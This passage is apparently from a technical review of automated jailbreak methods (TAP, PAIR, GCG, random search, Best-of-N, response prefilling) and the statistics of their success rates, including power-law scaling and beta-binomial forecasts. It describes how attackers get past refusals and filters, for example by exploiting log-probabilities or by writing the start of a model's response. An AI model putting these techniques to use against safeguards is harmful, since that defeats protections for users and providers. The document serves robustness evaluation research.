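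The TAP paper also reports tests with a Llama Guard filter between the target and the attacker, which replaced unsafe responses with a refusal. On GPT-4o, the filter tripled the mean number of queries to 50, while TAP's success rate went from 94% to 96%. The success rate alone therefore doesn't show the filter's effect.

Newer models have resisted TAP better, at least on the related task of prompt injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adapted TAP to this task and tested it on GPT-5. The best version succeeded in 4.7% of attempts, but its successes were spread widely enough to compromise 30% of the pairs of user task and injected task. Suffixes that GCG had found on open models succeeded less than 1% of the time.

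### Random search: keeping whatever raises a log-probability

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) uses a suffix, as GCG does, but searches for it without the gradient. The program repeatedly changes a few of the suffix's tokens at random. After each change, it sends one query and reads the log-probability that the response opens with a sign of compliance. It keeps the change if the log-probability has risen and otherwise restores the old suffix. The search allows up to 10,000 steps and up to ten restarts.

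Random search stores only the best suffix so far and its score. It uses no attacker model, and the judge does not affect which changes are kept. Because it lacks GCG's shortlist of promising swaps, it needs more measurements, much as Square does on image classifiers.

The paper reports success rates of 100% on many models, using the same 50 requests as TAP and again requiring a score of ten out of ten from GPT-4 as judge. Besides random search, Andriushchenko and colleagues used a hand-written prompt template and *self-transfer*, which starts the search on a hard request from a suffix that worked on an easier one. On the smallest Llama 2 model, the template alone succeeded on none of the requests, adding random search raised this to about half, and adding self-transfer raised it to all of them. On GPT-3.5, the template alone was enough. For GPT-4o, they had to write a new template, which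 raised the success rate from 0% to 72% before any search. The reported success rates therefore depend on skilled people studying each model, as well as on automated search.

R2D2 is a language model that Mazeika and colleagues trained to withstand GCG. According to figures that Andriushchenko and colleagues take from *HarmBench*, GCG broke it on 6% of requests, PAIR on 48% and TAP on 61%, although GCG has full access to the model and the other two see only text. R2D2 had learned to refuse requests with a suffix attached, and PAIR and TAP do not attach one. This explains the gap more simply and better than masked gradients, which the same pattern would suggest in an image classifier. Masking would not have stopped random search, which needs no gradient, yet random search with the usual template and self-transfer succeeded on only 12% of requests. When Andriushchenko and colleagues switched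 to a template with a different structure, that template alone succeeded on 90%, and random search raised this to 100%. The training had made R2D2 robust to one form of attack, so a tester who used only that form would have overestimated its robustness.

### What happens when the interface returns only text

Random search depends on small improvements to the prompt that show up in the target's log-probabilities but don't change its response. If the target returns only text, the program gets a refusal both before and after such a change and has no basis for keeping it.

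A tester could try to estimate the probability of compliance, p, by sampling. The first compliant response takes about 1/p queries on average. If p is one in ten thousand, it would take roughly 10,000 queries to see any sign that a single change has helped, and about 100 million to search 10,000 changes. At temperature zero, sampling fails until compliance becomes the most likely opening.

Partial access to log-probabilities still helps. OpenAI's interface returned them for only the twenty most likely tokens, and Andriushchenko and colleagues found that this was not a serious obstacle. Noise was a bigger problem. When they sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed, the log-probability of the first token still varied. Because of this variation, a random search on such a model will sometimes keep a change that did nothing and discard one that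 helped.

Anthropic's interface returned no log-probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues could not run the search on Claude models. They instead tried suffixes found on GPT-4, which worked for every request on Claude 3 Sonnet and for none on Claude 3 Opus or Claude 2.1. They then used another feature of the interface, which let the user write the beginning of the model's response. This method required no search and, by GPT-4's count, worked for every request on every Claude model they tested, although GPT-4 wrongly counted some of the responses from Claude 2.1 as successes.

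Few closed models now seem to offer log-probabilities. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), which needed them for an unrelated purpose, obtained them for the first token from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The other closed interfaces it tried rejected the request or returned nothing usable. A model that withholds log-probabilities can still give a search some signal. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) ran successful searches on Claude models that return only text.

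Researchers use random search even to check open-weight models, for which anyone can compute log-probabilities. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) ran one short search per request, without restarts, and describes the resulting success rates as a lower bound on what a larger budget would achieve. Any search that stops early may likewise understate the success rate of a longer one.

### What counts as a query

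Chao and colleagues describe PAIR as orders of magnitude more efficient than GCG, but the size of the advantage depends on whether it is measured in queries or time. On Vicuna, PAIR's successful runs took 10 queries on average, against 256,000 for GCG, a factor of 25,600. PAIR took 34 seconds per request and GCG took 1.8 hours, a factor of about 190.

The query counts for GCG and PAIR measure different things. GCG runs 500 steps and evaluates 512 candidate suffixes in each, and Chao and colleagues count every evaluation as a query. Each evaluation only computes the loss on a short fixed opening of the response, whereas a PAIR query produces a whole response. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead limits every attack to ten steps. Each step in its version of GCG evaluates 128 candidates, so ten steps would be 1,280 queries by Chao and colleagues' count.

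Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer to measure computation. They estimate the number of arithmetic operations for one pass through a model as

C ≈ 2NL

where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens. A PAIR step costs one pass each through the attacker model, the target and the judge. A GCG step costs a pass through the target for every candidate, plus the gradient, a full response and the judge. To break half of the requests on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, GCG needed about ten times as much computation as PAIR. That is a much smaller gap than the query counts suggest, though GCG ran here in a much shorter version.

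The judge can add a lot of computation that the query count leaves out. Ehghaghi and colleagues exclude judge calls from the query budget but include them when measuring computation. In their tests, the target wrote 180 to 320 tokens per response, while the judge read around 2,000. By their formula, a judge as large as the target would use more than five times as much computation per query as the target.

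Computation is hard to measure for a closed model, because outsiders do not know how many parameters it has. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts calls to the target, which anyone can observe and which providers limit and monitor. Every response counts as one call, even if several come back from a single batched request. The paper records calls to the attacker model separately, since a method can reduce target calls by shifting work to the attacker. ReNeLLM, a rewriting attack in the comparison, needed only 3.9 target calls on average, but it could call the attacker model many times before it sent anything to the target. TAP's off-topic check similarly reduces queries to the target by adding work for the evaluator.

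Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the limit on responses, the number of search streams, the stopping rule and any calls to auxiliary models. They also recommend using separate judges to guide the search and to decide the final result. The main published results for PAIR and TAP used the same model for both, so a wording that fooled the judge would end the search and also count as a success. However, Mehrotra and colleagues also labeled responses by hand and found a similar pattern.

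### How much is the feedback worth?

If refusals help in choosing the next query, methods that use them should outperform one that ignores them, given the same number of queries. He et al. tested this on 200 HarmBench requests, with at most 100 calls to the target model per request. The attacker was an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the judge was a newer version of Llama Guard.

| Target | PAIR | TAP | Best-of-N |
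|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 79.5% | 91.5% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 74.5% | 94.5% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 85.0% | 54.5% |
| Average of five targets | 60.8% | 70.3% | 81.3% |

Best-of-N did best on average, but not on every target. On GPT-4o, both methods that use feedback did far better than Best-of-N. On the smaller Llama model, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five queries, but Best-of-N had overtaken it by the hundredth. Feedback appears to help most when few queries are allowed.

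The remaining two targets, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, account for the low averages of PAIR and TAP. PAIR broke 41.0% and 30.5% of requests on them and TAP 58.0% and 22.5%, while Best-of-N broke 92.0% and 71.0%. He et al. saw another feedback-based attack fail on these models and suggest that their refusals are so uniform that an attacker model learns little from them. This may also explain the PAIR and TAP results, since an attacker model without useful feedback can only guess, and random alterations do so with less compute.

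This comparison probably understates the value of feedback. A 7-billion-parameter attacker is weak by current standards, and a stronger one might learn more from the same refusals. Nasr and colleagues gave a related kind of search much more computation and fitted it to each defence. Their search succeeded more than 95% of the time against two defences that add instructions to the prompt to stop prompt injection, where a fixed set of known attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time. They conclude that running generic attacks such as GCG and TAP on a small budget does not adequately test a defence.

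The methods also differ in whether their attempts are independent, which determines whether the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ can apply to their results. Best-of-N comes closest to independence, because no attempt depends on the text of an earlier response. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), which analysed the Best-of-N data, originally called the attempts independent but later corrected this, because Hughes and colleagues had stopped sampling each request at its first success. Easy requests therefore have shorter records than hard ones. The table gives the budgets from the original papers, with the TAP figure derived from its limits on tree size.

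| Method | Access | Feedback | Largest budget per request | Independent attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Text only | Responses and judge's scores, which the attacker model reads | 90 queries | Between streams, but not within one |
| TAP | Text only | Responses and scores, which also decide which branches continue | Between 300 and 400 queries | No |
| Random search | Text and log-probabilities | Whether a compliant opening became more likely | 10,000 steps, with up to ten restarts | No |
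| Best-of-N | Text only | None, except that a success ends the run | 10,000 queries | Yes, apart from the stopping rule |

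## Why does success rise with more attempts, and why as a power law?

Best-of-N is the easiest of the published methods to analyse, because no attempt depends on an earlier response. When Hughes and colleagues ran it on a range of models, its success rate rose with the number of attempts along a regular curve called a power law. The overall rate approaches certainty much more slowly than the chance of breaking any single request should, because some requests are far harder to break than others.

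### What Best-of-N does, and how often it works

Best-of-N randomly changes only surface features of the request, such as its capitalisation, and leaves it readable. The method also works on requests in images or speech, where it randomly varies features such as the font or background noise.

Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench and allowed up to 10,000 attempts on each. GPT-4o judged the responses, and people reviewed every apparent success. A response counted as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete. This is less strict than the score of ten out of ten required in the TAP and random-search papers.

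Best-of-N succeeded on 89% of the requests for GPT-4o, 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Sending each request once, unaltered, succeeded on 0.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Within the first 100 attempts, Best-of-N succeeded on 41% of requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for GPT-4o. More than half of all successes on the Claude and GPT models came in those first 100 attempts, compared with only 22% to 30% on the Gemini models.

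Chance affects both how the program alters the request in each attempt and which response the model produces. To separate these effects, Hughes and colleagues measured a *resampling baseline*, the success rate from sending the unchanged request many times. With 500 attempts at each text request, Best-of-N succeeded on between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as the baseline, depending on the model. They also ran Best-of-N at temperature zero, which removes nearly all the randomness in the response. Success rates on text fell by between 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 (Gemini 1.5 Pro). For most models, then, the alterations matter more than the randomness in the response.

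An altered prompt that succeeds once often fails when it is sent again. When the team resent successful prompts at temperature 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful response 46% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro only 15%. These rates are far higher than for a typical first attempt, so some alterations weaken the model's refusals, but the team found no pattern in which ones. The *single-attempt success probability* of a request, p, is therefore an average over all the alterations the program might make and all the responses the model might give.

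### The law

Hughes and colleagues found that the average success rate roughly follows

−log(ASR@k) ≈ a · k^(−b)

where the logarithm is natural, and a and b are positive constants fitted to each model. The quantity on the left is zero when every request has been broken, and grows as the success rate falls. When the success rate is high, it is close to the *shortfall*, 1 − ASR@k. At a success rate of 90%, for example, it is 0.105 and the shortfall is 0.1.

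The constant a is the value of −log(ASR@k) at one attempt, and b controls how fast that value shrinks as k grows. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies −log(ASR@k) by 10^(−b). If b is 0.3, that factor is about a half, whether the tester goes from 10 attempts to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. Plotting −log(ASR@k) against k with logarithmic scales on both axes gives a straight line.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues reused these data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and fitted the constants below. The last three columns show success rates calculated from the formula.

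| Target | a | b | k = 1 | k = 100 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.637 | 0.492 | 3% | 69% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 3.639 | 0.395 | 3% | 55% | 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.436 | 0.312 | 3% | 44% | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6.158 | 0.303 | 0.2% | 22% | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.296 | 0.256 | 0.2% | 14% | 55% |

The first three models start at about the same success rate but differ by 25 points after 100 attempts. The formula fits well, but it is two to five points too high where Hughes and colleagues give measured values for 100 or 10,000 attempts.

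Some curves also depart from a straight line. For GPT-4o, −log(ASR@k) bends slightly downwards, so success grew faster than the power law predicts. The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 level off after many attempts, but Hughes and colleagues attribute this to errors by their judge, which was also GPT-4o. When the judge wrongly flagged a response as a jailbreak, the program stopped working on that request. A reviewer then overruled the judge, and the request counted as unbroken with attempts left unused.

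The power law also appears outside jailbreaking. Brown and colleagues had found it in 2024 with mathematics problems. They gave small open models 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct.

### Why a single request should not follow the law

If attempts at a single request are independent, ASR@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The shortfall is (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that every attempt fails. Each further attempt multiplies it by 1 − p, so it shrinks exponentially. With p = 0.05, the shortfall is 60% after 10 attempts, 0.6% after 100, and about 5 × 10⁻²³ after 1,000.

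A power law falls much more slowly than an exponential. With the value of b for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cutting −log(ASR@k) to a tenth takes about 1,600 times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted each request's curve separately and found that the individual curves fell exponentially, while their average followed the power law. That finding alone doesn't explain why the average falls so much more slowly than the individual curves.

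### How hard requests slow the average

Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a request succeeds. After k attempts, a request with p well above 1/k has almost certainly been broken, and one with p well below 1/k almost certainly has not. The average shortfall is therefore close to the share of requests with p below 1/k. Ten times as many attempts lowers this threshold by a factor of ten, and how much the shortfall shrinks depends on how many requests remain below the new threshold.

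Two invented sets of requests both have an average p of 0.05. In the first, p is spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, while in the second, every request has p = 0.05.

| Attempts | ASR@k, p spread from 0 to 0.1 | ASR@k, every p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 38% | 40% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 99% | nearly 100% |

After ten attempts, the two sets have nearly the same shortfall. After 100, the shortfall is 10% for the first set and 0.6% for the second. The 10% follows from the rule of thumb, because p in the first set is spread evenly up to 0.1, so a tenth of the requests have p below 1/100. A hundredth have p below 1/1,000, which gives the 1% shortfall in the last row. From about 100 attempts onwards, the first set's shortfall is close to 10/k, a power law with b = 1, even though every request in the set follows an exponential curve.

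Schaeffer and colleagues proved two theorems that make this precise. Let f(p) be the density of requests, so that f(p) dp is the share whose single-attempt success probability lies between p and p + dp. The first theorem gives a sufficient condition for the law. If the density behaves like a power of p near zero,

f(p) ≈ C · p^(b−1) as p → 0

for some positive constants C and b, then for large k

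−log(ASR@k) ≈ C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For a given b, Γ(b) is just a constant.

The proof starts from the average shortfall, which is the integral of (1 − p)ᵏ f(p) over all p. When k is large, only very small values of p contribute much, and for those (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−kp). Substituting u = kp then takes k outside the integral:

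∫ C p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = C k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

Because the shortfall is small, −log(ASR@k) is almost equal to it. In the even-spread example, f(p) is 10 for p up to 0.1, so C = 10, b = 1 and Γ(1) = 1, which gives the shortfall of 10/k.

The second theorem is the converse. If −log(ASR@k) ≈ A · k^(−b) for large k, then

f(p) ≈ (A / Γ(b)) · p^(b−1) as p → 0

The law therefore holds at large k only if the density has this shape near zero. The theorem assumes that f is reasonably smooth there and that no group of requests has p exactly zero. Attempts on those requests would never succeed, so the success rate would level off below 100%.

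All the fitted values of b are below 0.5, so b − 1 is negative and f(p) grows without limit as p approaches zero. Real request sets therefore have many more very hard requests than the even-spread example. If every request had a p above some fixed minimum, the average shortfall would eventually shrink exponentially.

It is less clear why difficulty is spread like this. Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures: benchmark builders deliberately include items of varying difficulty, and researchers are more likely to pursue and report a striking pattern such as a power law. If the first is right, b depends on the choice of requests as well as on the model.

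Some evidence suggests that difficulty depends partly on the request itself. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each one took, and for most pairs of models the rankings correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. But the ranking for a version of Llama 3 with a defence called circuit breakers correlated at only 0.3 to 0.5 with the others. That defence seems to change which requests are hard, as well as making them harder overall.

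### Why Llama 3 8B departed from the law

On the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, success rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that Best-of-N broke every request within the budget, so no group of very hard requests slowed the average. The curves for individual requests were exponential, as on the other models.

Hughes and colleagues report a success rate of 94% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Human reviewers changed some of the judge's successes to failures, which is the most likely reason the rate was below 100%. If so, a few requests may have been harder than the data suggested, and the judge's errors partly explain why the data contain no group of hard requests.

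### Estimating ASR@k from a limited number of attempts

To test this explanation, researchers have to estimate success probabilities from a limited number of attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) provides the standard method, which it used to measure how often at least one of k generated programs passes its tests. ASR@k is the same calculation.

The tester makes n attempts at a request, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that request is

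1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. The formula gives the percentages in the earlier invented example of requests A to J, such as the 27% for request C at k = 10.

This estimator is *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the test. The k independent attempts in any given group all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the average share of all-failure groups is also (1 − p)ᵏ, which is the true shortfall.

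A simpler approach is to substitute c/n for p in the formula, giving 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ. Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is consistently too low. It is equivalent to drawing k attempts from the n with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn twice. Errors in c/n also don't cancel out, because underestimating p raises the estimated chance that all k attempts fail by more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

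The bias can be large. Suppose the true p is 0.01 and a tester makes 100 attempts to estimate ASR@100, whose true value is 63%. The unbiased estimator gives 100% if any attempt succeeds and 0% otherwise, which averages 63% over many repetitions. The simpler formula averages only 47%. Because the unbiased estimate for one request can still be far from the true value, it helps to make more than k attempts and to average over many requests. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts for values of k up to 100.

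The estimator is unbiased only if the tester fixes n in advance. The Best-of-N data do not meet this condition because each run ended once it had found a jailbreak. Stopping at the first success makes a request look easier than it is, since an early success produces a short record with a high success rate. With p = 0.01, a tester who always stopped at the first success would get an average c/n of 4.7%, almost five times the true value.

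Hughes and colleagues made their attempts in batches of 60, which reduces the error for easy requests. If each record contains whole batches, the average for p = 0.01 falls to about 1.4%. For p = 0.001 it is still 0.3%, three times the true value. The error is worst for hard requests, which determine b. It raises the estimated success rate more at small k than at large k, which tends to make the estimate of b too low.

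Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge the problem but consider it a minor correction that leaves their theorems unchanged. They suspect it explains why their two ways of estimating b agreed less closely for jailbreaks than for mathematics problems. Their plots of individual requests are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the estimator uses only n and c, not the order of the outcomes, and so could not have revealed a success rate that changed during a run.

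### Is the exponent really constant?

Newer experiments, in which the program kept going after each success, cast doubt on the power law. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests on two small Qwen models, and argues that b rises with the number of attempts instead of staying constant.

In Biroli's model of the attack, −log p follows a bell curve across requests, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The density of requests therefore falls faster than any power of p as p approaches zero, which leaves fewer very hard requests than a power law would. As the number of attempts k increases, the hard requests that remain are used up sooner than the power law predicts, and the exponent rises slowly, with the logarithm of k.

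The measurements fit this. The exponent over a short stretch of the curve rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at hundreds of attempts. Part of that rise would appear even under an exact power law, because Biroli measures the shortfall rather than −log(ASR@k), and the shortfall barely changes while the success rate is low. But the exponent would then level off at b, and the measured exponent showed no sign of levelling off.

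Beyond a certain number of attempts, the curve became exponential, as it does for any finite set of requests. The average shortfall over 400 requests is the sum of 400 exponential curves divided by 400. Once the program has almost certainly broken every request but the hardest, only that request's curve still contributes noticeably to the average. Biroli checked this by drawing random subsets of the requests, and smaller subsets turned exponential earlier. The same effect may explain the result for Llama 3 8B, where the program could have broken nearly all 159 requests before using up its attempts. If so, the other models would also depart from the power law, given enough attempts.

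How many attempts it takes to reach the change depends on the judge. On the smaller Qwen model, it took around 100 attempts with a lenient judge, while the fitted model gives an estimate of about 20,000 with a stricter one. People agreed that only 14% of the responses flagged by the lenient judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter judge. The exponent rose under both judges, so the lenient judge's mistakes do not explain the rise.

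These results may not carry over to the larger models that Hughes and colleagues tested. Biroli used only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and adjusted the strength of the random changes so that a typical attempt succeeded 1% to 5% of the time. Most runs added noise to the numbers that represent the request inside the model, which requires white-box access. Random changes to the request's letters, as in the original Best-of-N, gave results with the same structure.

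In both accounts, the curve for each request is exponential, and differences in difficulty between requests slow the average. They differ over how many requests have a p close to zero, which is hard to measure because a request that has failed 10,000 times could have a p of 1 in 20,000 or 1 in a billion. If difficulty varies widely, Biroli's exponent rises so slowly that the curve could look like a straight line over the range that Hughes and colleagues tested, and the slight bend for GPT-4o is in the direction Biroli predicts. The disagreement matters most for predicting success beyond the tested number of attempts.

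## How far can a small test be extrapolated?

Running Best-of-N with 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests may require up to 1.59 million responses from the target, and a judge has to evaluate every one. A hundred attempts per request would require only 1% as many. But an attacker can automate the attempts and keep going, so an evaluator wants to estimate the success rate at 10,000 attempts without making them all.

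The unbiased estimator from Chen and colleagues can estimate success within k attempts only if the tester has made at least k attempts per request. Substituting each request's observed success rate for p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives an estimate for any k, but that estimate is always zero for a request that failed in all 100 attempts. A request with a true success rate of 1% per attempt has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row, and it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 10,000 attempts. A forecast therefore depends on how many of the requests that never succeeded in the test have a small chance of success rather than none.

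### Why a straight line is unreliable

The usual method of extrapolation relies on the straight line that the power law, in the form given in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, makes on logarithmic scales:

log(−log ASR@k) ≈ log a − b · log k

The tester estimates ASR@k for every k up to the number of attempts made, fits a least-squares line to those points, and extends it to larger k. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) identify four faults in this procedure.

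The points on the plot are not independent. If a request succeeded 3 times in 100 attempts, that count determines its estimate for every k from 1 to 100. A plot with 100 points therefore contains no more information than one count per request. Least squares treats the points as 100 separate measurements, which makes the line look much more certain than it is.

The data points also differ in reliability. For a request with p = 0.01 and 100 attempts, the standard deviation is 1 percentage point for the estimate of ASR@1 and 48 percentage points for the estimate of ASR@100. Averaging over many requests shrinks both standard deviations, but ordinary least squares still gives every data point the same weight.

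The data for Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law, and Biroli's measurements suggest that there may be many more such cases.

Even when the law holds, it holds only for large k, which a small test may never reach. Suppose the shortfall, 1 − ASR@k, is exactly 0.8/k^0.5 + 0.2/k^0.1. The first term is larger up to about 32 attempts, but the second shrinks more slowly and eventually determines the slope. A tester who drew a straight line on logarithmic scales through the shortfalls at 1 and 10 attempts would forecast a success rate of 97% at 10,000 attempts, when the true rate would be 91%.

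### Fitting the spread of difficulty

Kazdan and colleagues drop the line and estimate how p varies across requests. They assume that it follows a *beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β:

f(p) ∝ p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1)

A small α puts many requests close to zero, where they are hard to break, and a large β leaves few requests that succeed on most attempts. The method has three steps:

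1. The tester makes nᵢ attempts at each request i and counts the successes, sᵢ.
2. For any α and β, a formula called the *beta-binomial distribution* gives the probability of each count, C(nᵢ, sᵢ) · B(sᵢ + α, nᵢ − sᵢ + β) / B(α, β), where B is a standard function called the beta function. A program multiplies these probabilities over all requests and finds the α and β that make the product largest.
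3. The forecast is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over the fitted distribution, which works out as ASR@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β).

Step 2 uses the counts directly, without converting them into success rates. A count of zero is therefore evidence for a range of small values of p, not proof that p = 0. The results from the other requests help determine which of those values are plausible.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the same model in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They fitted α = 0.37 and β = 2.14 for Best-of-N's text alterations against GPT-4.1 mini. With those values, the formula gives success rates of 15% at one attempt, 77% at 100, 90% at 1,000 and 96% at 10,000. The measured rate at 1,000 attempts was 92.6%.

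Forecasts from the beta distribution also follow a power law once k is large, with exponent α, because the distribution's density behaves like p^(α−1) near zero. Its advantage is at small k, where it models the curve's bend instead of fitting a straight line.

Schaeffer and colleagues had already fitted a distribution of this kind in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, but they first sorted the observed success rates into bins. Kazdan and colleagues show that this binning puts too much weight on very small values of p, so forecasts for large k are too low.

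### Spending more attempts on the hardest requests

The hard requests determine the success rate at large k, so learning whether an easy one succeeds 25% or 75% of the time barely improves the forecast. Kazdan and colleagues therefore make each new attempt on the request with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts.

At the start no request has succeeded, so each gets one attempt. Those that succeed get no more attempts until every other request has also succeeded once. An easy request may get one or two attempts in the whole test, while a hard one gets hundreds.

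Kazdan and colleagues support this rule with a calculation for the simpler method of substituting observed rates into the formula. That method's forecast is most precise when the number of attempts at each request is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), where p is the request's success rate per attempt and k is the number of attempts being forecast. This quantity is largest at p = 1/(2k), so for a forecast at 1,000 attempts, requests that succeed about once in 2,000 attempts should be tested most. Much easier requests will almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts and much harder ones almost certainly won't, so neither kind adds much uncertainty. The rule only approximates this allocation, since it keeps testing requests that may never succeed.

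Choosing requests this way would bias the observed success rates, much as stopping at the first success does, but it does not bias the fit in the same way. The choice of the next request depends only on outcomes the program has already recorded, so it multiplies the probability in step 2 by a factor that doesn't involve α or β. Including that factor doesn't change the best-fitting values.

On artificial data, the choice of fitting method affected forecast error more than the allocation of attempts did. Kazdan and colleagues drew success probabilities for 64 problems uniformly between 0 and 1, allowed 256 attempts in all, and forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts. With attempts shared equally, the binned method had a typical error of 17 percentage points and the beta-binomial 0.4. Concentrating attempts on the hardest problems cut these errors to 5 and 0.2 points. However, the test favoured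 the beta-binomial, because a uniform distribution is a beta distribution with α = β = 1.

The allocation rule helps most when a few requests are hard and most are easy. If nearly all requests are hard, few drop out early and the program divides its attempts almost equally. The savings are therefore likely to be smallest on the most robust models.

### Tests against 10,000 attempts per request

Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on existing records of attempts at programming problems, mathematics problems and jailbreaks, with 100 to 200 items in each set. They treated the success rate from 10,000 attempts per item as the true rate, and scored each method's forecasts for k between 10 and 1,000 based on a small sample of those attempts. In the main comparison, the sample was 10,000 attempts across all items, or roughly 50 to 100 per item. The beta-binomial with concentrated sampling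 made the most accurate forecasts across the models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

Two details weaken this result as evidence about jailbreaks. The jailbreak records came from Hughes and colleagues, whose program stopped attempting a request once it had succeeded, so the records are hard to reconcile with 10,000 attempts at every request. The straight-line method may also have been at a disadvantage, because the regression equation printed in Kazdan and colleagues' paper lacks one of the two logarithms. A line fitted to that equation can predict success rates above 100%, and they report that the method often did. The power law avoids this because exp(−a · k^(−b)) is always below 1.

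Other evidence still favours fitting a distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues used the correct form of the law on artificial data with a known exponent, b, and their binned method estimated it with about a tenth of the relative error of a straight-line fit. Feng and colleagues also collected new jailbreak data, making 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests without stopping when one succeeded. They tested three attacks on two models, each with two judges, and forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 randomly chosen attempts per request.

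Their preferred forecast starts from the measured success rate at 100 attempts and uses only α from the fit:

ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@100) · (100/k)^α

The table gives their results for Best-of-N's text alterations. The "simple" forecast substitutes each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Target | Judge | Measured at 1,000 | Simple forecast | Fitted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
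| GPT-4.1 mini | HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench classifier | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1 mini | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |

Across all twelve combinations of attack, target and judge, the fitted forecast was wrong by 1.7 percentage points on average and the simple one by 12.0. The largest error in a fitted forecast was an underestimate of 6 points. The beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine combinations. In the other three, either the fit was borderline or too many requests almost always or almost never succeeded, but the forecasts were still fairly accurate.

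These forecasts extrapolated only tenfold beyond the data, and Kazdan and colleagues also stopped scoring at 1,000 attempts. Neither test shows that a few hundred attempts are enough to predict the success rate at 10,000. A sample of 100 attempts provides little information about requests with p far below 1 in 100. For those requests, the forecast depends on the assumed shape of the beta distribution, which can make it too high or too low.

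A beta distribution has no group of requests at exactly p = 0, so its forecast always approaches 100% as k grows, which is too high if some requests can never succeed. Feng and colleagues suggest adding such a group. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a later study of a stronger attack, needed this change because many requests never succeeded in 100 attempts. It still found that a single beta distribution could not describe the remaining requests, some of which broke on nearly every attempt and many only rarely.

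If Biroli is right that there are fewer very hard requests than a power law implies, forecasts will be too low. Feng and colleagues found that their remaining errors were more often underestimates than overestimates, which fits this account. However, they had not identified the cause or tested the most expensive frontier models.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

A developer releasing a model also has to deal with people sending a huge number of different prompts, most of them only once. A test of a thousand prompts may miss the one in a hundred thousand that works. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt will be before anyone has found it.

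Jones and colleagues use each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single response to that exact prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. This differs from the p of the earlier sections, which averages over many alterations of a request. In most of their experiments, the behaviour was producing one specific harmful sentence. They could calculate the chance of that sentence directly from the model's log-probabilities, which let them measure probabilities far too small to detect by sampling.

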